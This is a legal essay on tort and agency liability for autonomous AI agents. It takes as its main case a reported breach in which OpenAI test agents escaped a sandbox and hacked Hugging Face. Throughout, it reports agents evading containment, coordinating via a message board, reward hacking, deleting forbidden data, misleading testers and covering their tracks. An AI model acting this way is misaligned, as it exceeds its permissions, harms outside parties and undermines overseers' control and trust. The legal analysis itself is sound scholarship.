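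US courts ask much the same question. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. In its best-known example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might have shot someone, not because the gun was heavy, so the hunter isn't liable for the broken toe.

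### The July breach at three levels of generality

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes it, because the court compares the harm that happened with the harm a reasonable person would have anticipated. All three descriptions below are accurate, but each leads to a different answer about how foreseeable the harm was on July 7, the day OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

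| What happened | Could a reasonable developer have anticipated it? |
|---|---|
| Agents that were practising break-ins got into computers they had no permission to use | Yes, since OpenAI's agents had already done this to its own systems |
| Agents escaped from a security test and broke into another company's systems | Probably, depending on the evidence about earlier escapes |
| About 700 agents, organised through an improvised message board, broke into Hugging Face for clues about a check that the test's scorer never made | No |

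Hugging Face's lawyers would have preferred the broadest description and OpenAI's lawyers the narrowest. *Hughes* makes the narrowest hard to defend, because the message board and the imaginary check, like the paraffin vapour, explain only how the harm came about. Hugging Face would have suffered the same harm, compromised servers, if a single agent had broken in for some other reason. The broadest description is too wide because it includes break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, which harmed nobody else. A court would probably choose something close to the middle one.

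The Restatement's test gives the same result more directly. Letting agents practise break-ins with reduced safeguards and poor monitoring is careless mostly because they might break into a real system, which is what happened. If one of the agents had instead posted a false story about a Hugging Face employee, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that the harm came from a different risk.

OpenAI had also tried to cut the test off from the internet, which suggests that someone there had considered what the agents might do with access. OpenAI could reply that isolation is routine, and that foreseeing a danger doesn't mean foreseeing that the precautions against it will fail. That reply would have been fair until May, when the agents started getting around the precautions.

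### Does unpredictability help the developer?

Liability requires foreseeable harm, so a developer could argue in its defence that the harm its model caused was unforeseeable. The argument would be that a model's behaviour comes from training, not from instructions that a programmer wrote, so even the people who built it can't predict what it will do on a new task.

According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the UKJT noted in the January draft of its Legal Statement that AI can find unexpected ways to reach an objective, and that a reasonable programmer might have had difficulty predicting how it would fail.

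A person can foresee a kind of harm without being able to predict the exact act that will cause it. Someone who lights a firework whose stick is broken can't predict which way it will fly. This doesn't excuse them if the firework breaks a window, because the unpredictable flight is the reason not to light it. Similarly, a developer who knows that its agents sometimes ignore limits can foresee that they will ignore some limit, even if it can't say which.

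The final Legal Statement, published in July, comes close to this position. As quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it concludes that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" suggest that a developer can't avoid liability by showing that it failed to predict the particular act. Pinsent Masons reads the Statement to mean that liability becomes more likely as a system can do more without human input.

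This reply needs a limit, or every harm would be foreseeable and negligence would become strict liability. If the café owner knows that the floor-washing robot sometimes starts at the wrong hour, it is foreseeable that someone will slip and break a wrist. Suppose the robot can also order its own detergent, and one night it uses the café's account to cancel a neighbour's electricity. The owner knew the robot was unpredictable in a general sense, but had no reason to expect this from the early washing. A claimant therefore needs evidence that the robot tended towards a fairly specific kind of act.

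In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) describes a strong tendency among AI agents towards "reward hacking", which means reaching a goal in a way that the person who set it didn't intend, sometimes by outright cheating. Her examples include agents that accessed and deleted data that was supposed to be off limits, renamed files to mislead human testers, and covered their tracks. A developer who knows about this can foresee that an agent with a difficult task may break rules to finish it. On that basis, the July breach would have been foreseeable, and the incident involving Andrew's place in the gym queue probably would have been too.

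The position is less clear when a general-purpose model causes harm in a use that its developer never considered. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that such developers are less likely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or "insufficiently tested". This makes sense if a customer put the model to an untested use, but it would be strange for a developer's liability to be reduced because it failed to do testing it should have done.

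### Evidence that developers knew

Foreseeability is an objective test, so it isn't enough for a company to say it was surprised. *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report carried by The Straits Times after the first disclosures, said that OpenAI's developers had not anticipated the escape. That may be true of the people running the test, but a court would still ask what they should have expected, given the warnings the company had already received.

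A company's own records are the most useful evidence for a claimant. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that people at OpenAI noticed the agents' forbidden internet access in May and disallowed it, but agents went on exploiting vulnerabilities to get online through May and June. OpenAI therefore had reason to know that its agents would try to escape and that its first fix had not worked.

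Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the unreleased model had also broken out of OpenAI's internal sandboxes during other tests, but had not gone on to attack another company in those cases. OpenAI did not say when these escapes happened. A claimant would need the dates, because only an escape before the Hugging Face breach could have put OpenAI on notice. It also matters when OpenAI learned of the June breach of the Australian Medicare portal. If anyone at OpenAI knew about it by July 7, the company would have had an example of an attack on an outsider.

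Developers' published safety reports can also put the whole industry on notice. According to Fortune, Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model escaped from a sandbox during safety testing and got onto the internet to send an email. Another company's incident is weaker evidence of foreseeability than a developer's own, since the models and precautions differ. But a ship's engineer is expected to know what other engineers know about oil, and it seems reasonable to expect the few companies that build frontier models to read each other's reports.

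Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, calls it an "open secret" among AI developers that "an incident like this has been expected for a long time". If several engineers said the same under oath, OpenAI would find it very hard to argue that the breach was unforeseeable.

But she then writes, more usefully for the defence, that the best scientists and engineers in the world still don't know how to prevent such an incident. A defendant could accept that the harm was foreseeable but argue that no reasonable precaution would have stopped it.

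### Executives' warnings and the Public Citizen lawsuit

AI executives have publicly warned about their own industry for years, and some plaintiffs are now using those warnings against them. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report, names the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The nonprofits want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best.

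The complaint cites comments by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and by Elon Musk about AI's potential to destroy civilisation, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. It also cites a more recent and more precise statement from Anthropic's November 10 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the harm from an AI catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Companies usually word such filings carefully, so Anthropic would find it difficult to dismiss this statement as an offhand remark.

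The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair business practices and are not claiming damages for negligence. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance (an interference with public health, safety or comfort) and endangering computer systems. To show that they have been harmed themselves, they say they had to divert resources from other work. The court does not appear to have ruled on these claims yet.

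Warnings about the end of civilisation would probably be less useful in an ordinary negligence case than they sound. Under the Restatement's test, the claimant's harm has to come from the risk that made the conduct careless. Musk's remark that AI could lead to "civilization destruction" concerns a different risk from that of an agent deleting a shop's customer records. A lawyer could argue that losing control of agents is the common cause of both, but a page from a safety report about agents that delete files would be far more persuasive. Executives who talk about catastrophe may also be describing future systems or those of other companies.

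In a blog post of August 26, OpenAI called the breach a warning shot and wrote that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI's prediction that many models from other developers, including open source ones, will soon be about as capable. It also reports that Meta, like Anthropic, later disclosed that its own systems had gone rogue. These statements came too late to show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, but anyone suing over a later incident can cite them.

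Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that OpenAI could have relied on the lack of a precedent if it had been sued, but that later companies could not. Proving that someone could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he said in the report, which The Straits Times carried. Even his concession to OpenAI looks generous given the August documents, which show that the company had seen small versions of the incident for weeks.

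The scope of Calo's point depends on what counts as similar. A company that tests hacking agents in 2027 will have no excuse for failing to foresee an escape. The breach is much weaker evidence about an agent that manages a dentist's appointments, and a court might reasonably want evidence about agents of that type. Notice also counts against a developer only if the law expects it to respond, so a developer that read about the July breach and then added monitoring would be in a much better position than one that did nothing.

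### Can an AI system's choice break the chain of causation?

The claimant also has to prove causation. The factual question is whether the harm would have happened without the carelessness, and the legal question is whether a later event is significant enough to relieve the careless person of liability. English lawyers say that such an event breaks the chain of causation, and US lawyers call it a superseding cause.

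A free and deliberate human act is the classic example of an event that breaks the chain of causation. Suppose a careless driver breaks a man's leg, and an old enemy of the man poisons him in hospital. The driver is liable for the broken leg but not for the death, even though the man would not have been in hospital without the accident. Natural events rarely break the chain. A careless camper remains liable if a gust of wind spreads the fire, though an extraordinary event, such as a meteorite hitting the injured man's ambulance, may break it.

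A developer might admit that it carelessly left the sandbox insecure but argue that the agents' decision to attack Hugging Face was an intervening act, like the poisoner's. HSF Kramer report that, on the analysis in the UKJT's January draft, the process by which an AI system learns new behaviour could count as an intervening act, much like an act of God, but courts would be slow to accept this because they prefer that some legal person pay for the harm. Freshfields, summarising the final version, describe autonomous acts as closer in substance to human decisions.

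When the poisoner's act ends the driver's responsibility, the victim's family can still sue the poisoner. But if an agent's choice ended the developer's responsibility, and no user or deployer had been careless, the victim would have nobody to sue. The comparison with human decisions otherwise favours the developer, but this seems a strong reason to treat an agent's choice differently from a person's, however similar their reasoning.

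Even a deliberate human act doesn't always break the chain of causation. In *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped from an island at night, took one yacht and damaged another, while the officers in charge were allegedly asleep. Although the offenders had acted freely and deliberately, the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable to the owner of the damaged yacht, because the officers were supposed to prevent this sort of escape. Under a similar rule in the Restatement, if an act was careless because someone else might do harm, the careless party can still be responsible when that person does it.

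The agents in July look a lot like the young offenders. OpenAI was supposed to keep them confined, it had reason to think they would try to leave, and they caused damage during and after their escape. A developer would therefore gain little from persuading a court that its agents choose as people do. It would do better to argue that their act was of an unforeseeable kind, and that argument would depend on the evidence about notice.

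### California's AB 316

California has settled part of this by statute. AB 316, codified as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to lawsuits against defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI, and provides that "it shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert ..."

The statute still allows a defendant to present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Under the comparative fault rule, a jury divides responsibility between several careless people by percentage.

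Suppose that a customer sues the café in California over the robot and the wet floor:

- The owner can't argue that the robot decided to wash the floor by itself and that its decision ended the owner's responsibility.
- The owner can argue that the customer fainted and would have fallen on a dry floor, which is evidence about causation.
- The owner can argue that the robot had worked perfectly for three years and nobody could have expected it to start at lunchtime, which is evidence about foreseeability.
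- The owner can blame the manufacturer for a bad software update. The jury might then assign 70% of the fault to the manufacturer and 30% to the owner, but it could not assign a share to the robot, which isn't a person.

An earlier version of AB 316 contained the ban without the exceptions. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might use the ban to exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in its analysis of that version, *AB 316* (2025), that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and defendants could still rebut it. The final text makes this explicit.

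The analysis also acknowledged that there were no examples of a defendant using the autonomy defence successfully. It cited Air Canada as a defendant that had tried, a description that relies on the press version of the airline's thin argument. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, stressed that the bill did little and left the claimant's burden of proof unchanged.

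AB 316 removes an argument that was probably weak already, and defendants can still use much of the same evidence for a different one. A developer in OpenAI's position could not tell a Californian jury that it isn't responsible because the agents acted autonomously, but it could say that nobody could have foreseen agents acting this way. The two arguments differ in law, because the second fails if the claimant proves notice, but a jury might find them hard to tell apart. The drafting adds to the confusion by treating evidence about causation and foreseeability as an affirmative defence, when evidence isn't a defence and the claimant has to prove both causation and foreseeability.

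The ban could still matter where the developer was clearly careless and the harm was clearly foreseeable. The developer's last remaining defence might then be to argue to the jury that an independent mind had intervened, and the judge would have to disallow that argument. The ban would also matter more as agents become more capable and it starts to seem natural to compare their acts with free human acts.

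The statute takes away one defence, but a claimant must still prove carelessness or some other wrong. According to Athrappully, the nonprofits suing the AI companies cite it in their complaint to argue that the companies are responsible for the conduct of the systems they develop. The statute's text doesn't support that broader claim.

### Proof when the system is opaque

Even if an agent's choice can't break the chain of causation, the claimant still has to prove factual causation, and the defendant is usually the person best placed to explain what happened. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think this problem cannot be solved because modern systems respond to their users and change course as they work, which makes the human and machine contributions to a result impossible to separate. They would replace the causation inquiries they call intractable with strict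 liability or no-fault compensation.

It can be impossible to say which ideas in a report came from the user and which from the AI, but a court deciding a negligence claim doesn't usually need to. The court asks whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had been careful, and sometimes this is easy to answer even when nobody understands the model. For example, if OpenAI had not run the test, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face.

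Causation is harder to prove when the alleged carelessness is a missing safeguard. The UKJT thinks the "but for" test will often remain workable, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists the methods the UKJT suggests for filling gaps in the evidence. A court can draw inferences from the known facts. It can also treat a claimant's evidence more generously if the defendant failed to keep records that would have settled the matter, as OpenAI did with about a tenth of its activity logs. Experts can run simulations with different inputs or safeguards and compare the results.

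Because models don't behave the same way every time, a simulation gives a rate rather than a yes or no. Suppose experts rerun a test 1,000 times without a safeguard that the developer carelessly left out, and the agents escape in 20 of the runs. With the safeguard, they escape in 8. The safeguard would have prevented about 12 of the 20 escapes, so there is a 60% chance that it would have prevented the one that harmed the claimant. That is more likely than not, so the claimant recovers in full. If the agents instead escape in 12 runs with the safeguard, it would have prevented only 8 of the 20 escapes. The chance is then 40%, and the claimant recovers nothing, even though the developer's carelessness made an escape two-thirds more likely (20 runs against 12).

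OpenAI has already given a future claimant some evidence of causation by estimating that its current monitoring would have raised an alert before the breach. OpenAI might reply that an alert would have changed nothing, since its on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue in June. But in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords said that a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that it would have made a second careless mistake.

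According to HSF Kramer, proof may fail because somebody destroyed the evidence or never collected it, or because the system is so opaque that no evidence could show why it acted as it did. English courts faced a version of the second problem in *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), where several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and science could not show whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. On that approach, the claimant in the 40% example could win. But English courts have not applied it outside personal injury, and the UKJT says only that some people argue they should.

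The final Statement adds that when several parties carelessly contribute to a single harm, and no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself, a claimant may only have to show that each one materially contributed. Mishcon de Reya describe this as one of the main changes from the draft. Suppose that badly supervised agents from five companies overload a hospital's booking site, and that the traffic from any four of them would have been enough. No company would be liable under the ordinary test, because the site would still have crashed without that company's traffic, but all five could be liable under the material contribution test. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply this test to AI.

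Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the liability gap over proving causation was more theoretical than real, because courts had found ways to deal with difficult cases. He added that "absolute certainty might await the outcome of cases". His main reason for optimism was that in practice a user decided to deploy the AI. That is true of most AI harm, and would have been true of OpenAI in July, but the user's decision may have been reasonable.

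The Statement is less confident about the most autonomous systems. According to A&O Shearman, it acknowledges that systems made of many agents can behave in unintended and unpredictable ways, and that at higher levels of autonomy courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing law. This is in tension with the conclusion that liability for autonomous acts is "highly likely". The two are consistent only if most autonomous acts today are of a foreseeable kind and fewer will be in future. That decline may not happen, because each new incident adds to what developers should foresee.

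### How people attribute causality to AI

In the United States, juries often decide whether harm was foreseeable and what caused it, and judges tell them to use common sense. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people make these common-sense judgments when an AI system breaks the law. They ran five online studies with people in Britain and the United States, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a short story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated the user and the AI system from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen the result.

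In the second study, different groups read different versions of the story. In one, the user told the AI to make money by hacking banks, which is misuse. In another, the user asked it only to make money and the AI chose to hack banks, which is overreach. In the last, the AI decided for itself that it wanted power, and hacked banks to get money for that purpose. The table gives the average ratings.

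| | Causality: AI / user | Blame: AI / user | Foreseeability: AI / user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

When nobody asked for the hacking, people saw the AI as its main cause. How much they saw the AI as the cause did not differ significantly between cases where it overreached and cases where it pursued its own goal, although many writers on AI risk consider the second far more alarming. People also gave the user a middling score for blame, even though the user had only asked for money.

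Defendants may not benefit when people put most of the blame on an AI system, even though the system can't pay anything. In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. When the AI had chosen the hacking by itself, people rated the developer about as highly as the AI for causality. The ratings for the user fell, while those for the AI hardly changed. People seem able to think that an AI made the choice and that its developer also caused the harm, which is roughly the view that AB 316 requires a court to take.

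The same study suggests that developers may not escape blame by skipping tests. In one version, the developer released the AI to beat its competitors even though its tests had shown that the AI could attack banks. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. People's ratings of the developer's causality and blame did not differ significantly between the two. When a malicious user ordered the hacking, people rated the developer that had ignored its tests as about as much of a cause as the user, so they might not have accepted the UKJT's comparison with a knife maker.

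People still judged humans more harshly than machines. The third study reversed the roles and had an AI ask a person for money, and the person chose to hack banks. Participants rated the person about 92 for causality, compared with 80 for the AI that had made the same choice.

How lawyers describe a system could also affect the result. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causality rating fell from 51 to 25, although their conduct was the same. A lawyer defending someone like Andrew might therefore want to explain the software in detail, while the claimant's lawyer might prefer to call it "the agent".

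These numbers are not predicted verdicts. The participants rated one kind of crime from a short description that left no doubt about the facts. They heard no witnesses, received no instructions from a judge and did not deliberate as a jury. They could also give everyone a high score, whereas a jury dividing fault must assign shares that add up to 100% and cannot assign any to the AI. Nobody seems to have tested yet what people do with the AI's share when a judge tells them it must go to someone else or to no one.

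## Agency law and the comparison with a rogue employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful. If a bakery's driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver, the bakery or both. The bakery can't defend itself by proving that it hired a good driver and serviced the van.

Weil used this rule to show how differently the law treats AI agents and employees. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, "OpenAI would be liable for the employee's wrongful conduct". Hugging Face would not have needed to prove that anyone had supervised the employee carelessly, whereas it would need to prove careless supervision of an AI agent.

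Lior gives several reasons for making employers pay for harm their employees cause. It is fair to hold people liable for harm from risky activities they entrust to others. The employer can usually insure against the loss, and it has a reason to choose, train and monitor its workers carefully. The rule also protects victims when the employee has no money. These reasons seem to apply at least as well to AI agents, which never have any money. But vicarious liability covers only acts within the scope of employment, and that limit matters most when an employee does something nobody asked for.

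### Detours and frolics

In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), a horse and cart knocked Joel down in Bishopsgate, in the City of London. Morison's driver was supposed to travel between a London mews and Finchley, but he had gone out of his way to visit a friend. The judge, Baron Parke, told the jury that Morison was liable if the driver had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". The jury found for Joel. Courts have repeated the "frolic" phrase ever since, including in the Ghanaian case *Attorney-General v. Dadey* (1971).

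An employee can disobey instructions and still be acting within the scope of employment. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Co.* (1862), a driver pulled his bus across the road to block a competitor, although the company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company was liable because he was still doing his job, however badly. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent if courts treated it as an employee. Rogue conduct by definition crosses a limit, but that alone would not put it outside the scope of employment.

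US courts traditionally asked whether the employee had acted at least partly to serve the employer, and they sometimes found that purpose on weak evidence. In a 1936 case, a drunken boatswain hit a sailor in his bunk, told him to get to work, and kept fighting. Judge Learned Hand concluded that the boatswain might have thought he was acting in the ship's interest.

In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (1968), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered the actions of a sailor for which nobody could suggest such a purpose. In March 1963, a Coast Guard ship was in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn. A seaman named Lane came back drunk after midnight and, for no reason anyone could discover, turned three large wheels on the dock wall about twenty times each, opening valves that let water into the dock's tanks. The ship tilted, slid off its blocks and fell against the wall,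 and part of the dock sank.

Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable anyway. In his view, a business cannot fairly disclaim accidents that are "characteristic of its activities", and sailors who come back drunk and damage things are a characteristic risk of running a ship. Liability did not require anyone to foresee that Lane would turn those wheels. Friendly also distinguished the foresight that matters in vicarious liability from the kind that matters in negligence. An employer has to expect its activities to cause some harm over the years even if it takes every reasonable precaution, and vicarious liability makes it pay for that harm.

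Friendly's test has limits. The government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar where he was drinking, or if he had recognised the dock's security guard as his wife's lover and shot him, because the shooting would have concerned his domestic life and not his work at sea.

English courts ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that it can fairly count as part of the job. The UK Supreme Court, in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), applied this test to an internal auditor named Skelton. He resented the supermarket for giving him a warning for minor misconduct. A few months later, Morrisons asked him to send payroll data for its entire workforce to the company's outside auditors. He did so, but also kept a copy, put it on a public website and sent it anonymously to three newspapers.

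Some of the affected employees sued Morrisons. The trial judge found that Morrisons was not itself at fault but was vicariously liable, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that Morrisons was not liable merely because Skelton's job gave him the opportunity to leak the data. The court found it "highly material" that he was pursuing a personal vendetta instead of his employer's business. Critics object that this revives the artificial inquiries into motive that the close-connection test was meant to replace.

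The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, also considers purpose. An employee's act is outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. Lane's employer would have had a good chance of winning under this rule. Morrisons might have lost under Friendly's rule, since a leak by a resentful employee is arguably a characteristic risk of giving employees access to payroll data.

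These limits mean that Weil's comparison holds only if the human employee was still doing the job. Suppose OpenAI had asked a human tester to exploit the test's target programs, and the tester had broken into Hugging Face for clues about the scoring. The tester would closely resemble the omnibus driver, because he used forbidden means to do assigned work. Friendly's test leads to the same result, since a business that has people practise break-ins should expect some of them to break into the wrong place. OpenAI could argue under *Morrison* that nobody had authorised the tester to touch an outside company's systems, but the connection with the assigned work seems close enough. The result would be different if the tester had stolen code to sell. So Weil's comparison probably holds for the July breach, but not for every break-in by an employee.

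The breach also shows why motive would be an awkward test for AI agents. The investigators had the agents' messages and written reasoning, which is more than courts usually have about an employee. Even so, the investigators' account of why the agents went to Hugging Face differs from OpenAI's.

### Why companies are not vicariously liable for software

The UKJT says that an AI system cannot commit a wrong under English law, so there is no liability to pass on to its owner. Mishcon de Reya report that the final Legal Statement keeps this position from the January draft.

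Mandagere (2026) points out in *You could be liable for not using AI* that an employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI carelessly. Companies act through people, so OpenAI could be vicariously liable if its on-call staff were careless when they let a suspicious test run continue in June.

English law partly fills the gap with non-delegable duties, which a person or organisation still owes after handing the work to someone else. Employers owe their staff a safe system of work, and hospitals owe their patients proper treatment. The UKJT imagines an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it took on. According to Mishcon de Reya, the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing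 the use of AI.

For the patient, this works much like vicarious liability for the tool. But such duties exist only in certain relationships and for certain dangerous activities, such as roadworks that endanger passers-by. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's patient or employee, and a court could help it only by creating a new duty.

The UKJT's analysis of causation also compares AI to a child. A child's deliberate act usually doesn't break the chain of causation, and the UKJT suggests that an AI system's act should be treated similarly. English parents are not vicariously liable for their children but can be liable for supervising them carelessly, so the comparison supports liability for negligence rather than vicarious liability.

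US law reaches the same result through its definition of an agent. An agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that under the Restatement only an individual, an organisation, a government or another entity that can hold rights and duties can be an agent. The Restatement's commentary classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way its user never expected, the legal consequences are the same as for any other malfunctioning instrument. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, has compared AI agents to a typewriter, a calculator and a fax machine.

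The instrument rule often attributes a program's messages to its user, but it leaves the victim of an accident to look for fault. If someone sends an order by fax, the order is theirs, even if the machine garbled it. But if the fax machine catches fire and burns down the office next door, the fire is not treated as the owner's act. The neighbour would have to prove that the owner was careless or that the machine was defective.

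### The café robot as employee, instrument and agent

The café with the floor-washing robot shows how much depends on the category. Suppose the owner told everyone to wash the floor only after closing time, and took reasonable care in choosing, training and supervising both the human cleaner and the robot.

| | What happens | Can the injured person sue whoever washed the floor? | Does the careful owner pay? |
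|---|---|---|---|
| Employee on the job | The cleaner washes the café floor at lunchtime without a sign, and a customer slips | Yes | Yes |
| Employee on a frolic | The cleaner borrows the café's machine to earn some cash at the barber's next door, and the barber's customer slips | Yes | No |
| Robot as an instrument | The robot washes the café floor at lunchtime, and a customer slips | No | No |
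| Robot as an agent, under the rules for employees | The robot washes the café floor at lunchtime, and a customer slips | No | Yes |

Suppose a café replaces its cleaner with a robot, and the robot harms a customer in the same way the cleaner could have while on the job. The customer loses the claim against the cleaner and the vicarious claim against the café's owner, and is left with a possible claim against the robot's manufacturer.

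Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, call this a liability gap. They argue that the law should be "tech-impartial", neither encouraging nor discouraging a new technology that creates the same level of risk as what it replaces. They propose a statute that would make companies vicariously liable for AI. Ayres and Balkin (2024) reach a similar principle by a different argument. They think AI agents have no intentions, so the law should judge them and their users by objective standards, and nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

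Abbott worried that the manufacturers of machines face too much liability. Lim and Morgan think the businesses that use the machines face too little, and both concerns can apply to the same robot.

### Extending the doctrine to AI agents

Lior would apply vicarious liability directly to AI agents, and thinks this would be simpler than applying it to people because the question of scope would not arise. In her view, AI agents exist only to carry out the purposes their creators gave them, even when they do so in a way nobody wanted, so they "have no frolics to engage in". Kolt quotes the legal scholar Margaret Radin, who similarly wrote in 2000 that a computer would not embark on a frolic of its own "except in science fiction".

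This is now a poor description of how AI agents behave. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their assigned tasks and collected credentials for the "collective", which is hard to describe as carrying out a purpose that anyone had given them.

A better argument for the same rule is that an AI agent has no private life. The frolic exception exists because employees have private lives, and it would be unfair to make an employer insure everything they do in them. The barber's floor, the friend in Joel's case and the wife's lover in Friendly's example have nothing to do with the employer. An AI agent runs because a company or person is running it, on computers that someone is paying for, so there is no separate part of its existence for which the employer can disclaim responsibility.

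Kolt more cautiously uses agency law to understand the problems with AI agents, without claiming that it already applies to them. He imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which products the agent may sell or how it may advertise them. Human agents often face such gaps, and the law requires them to interpret their instructions reasonably in light of what the principal wants, obey only lawful instructions, and sometimes ask for clarification.

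Agency law also requires agents to be loyal and to tell the principal important facts. Kolt thinks both duties are useful models for AI agents, which might otherwise use a customer's confidential information to train new models or serve the company that built them. A human agent generally can't hand work to a subagent without the principal's consent. An AI agent that starts copies of itself to finish a task raises the same issue, since the user may never have agreed to the copies.

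The usual ways of keeping human agents honest work less well on software. An employer can pay a bonus, withhold a promotion or fire someone, but an AI agent doesn't necessarily respond to money. A developer could train it to care about its own resources, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to solve. AI agents are also harder to monitor because they work so fast and in such large numbers. It is therefore more important that the law gives the companies behind an agent a reason to control it.

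Friendly doubted that his own ruling would do much to prevent accidents. He thought making shipowners pay was less likely to prevent them than making dock owners fit locks to their valves, and he based liability on fairness instead. The deterrence argument is stronger for AI developers than for the Coast Guard, because a developer can retrain a model, restrict its access or monitor it in ways that a shipowner can't with a sailor on leave.

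### Control and the choice of employer

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, raise a deeper objection, which is that liability rules depend on knowing who was in control. They describe the autonomy of AI agents with three terms:

- It is stochastic because chance affects the steps an agent takes, so two people who make the same request can get different results.
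- It is dynamic because the agent's behaviour depends on earlier exchanges with the user, and the user's next request depends on what the agent did.
- It is fluid because the agent's independence changes with the context and with the user's instructions.

Their example is a research agent that uses different sources from those the user specified, even against explicit guidance. They argue that liability models requiring clear attribution start to fail as control shifts between user and machine.

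The objection is a weaker argument against vicarious liability than it seems, because vicarious liability has never required control over each act. The Coast Guard had no control over Lane when he turned the wheels. According to the Restatement's commentary, a principal's control is always incomplete because "no agent is an automaton". Vicarious liability usually depends on the right to direct the work, and a company can have that right over an agent that behaves unpredictably.

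Mukherjee and Chang suggest that the law may have to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent. This might help claimants. If a court took that approach to an injury, a company could not reduce its liability by pointing to the part its machine played.

The objection is more serious when several companies are involved, because someone has to decide which of them is the employer. Courts have faced a similar question with borrowed workers. In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a mobile crane and its driver to a firm that was loading a ship, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The firm told the driver what to lift, but the harbour authority had hired him, and the firm could not tell him how to work the controls. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable.

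A person who uses a commercial AI agent is in much the same position as the loading firm. The user chooses the task, while the developer and deployer largely determine how the agent does it. This suggests that Andrew, whose agent got him into a full gym class, should not count as the agent's employer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. Andrew could hardly have prevented this once the agent was running.

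Lior would hold liable whoever has the most power to affect the agent's behaviour through monitoring, supervision and guidance. She expects this to be the developer at first and, as agents become more common, increasingly the owner or operator. If several parties share control, each would be liable for the whole loss, so the victim could collect from whichever could pay. This is fair to victims, but it might be expensive for a small business that has little control over an agent and a lot of insurance. Kolt suggests considering both who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it, which would usually be the same large companies.

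### The paradox of the straying agent

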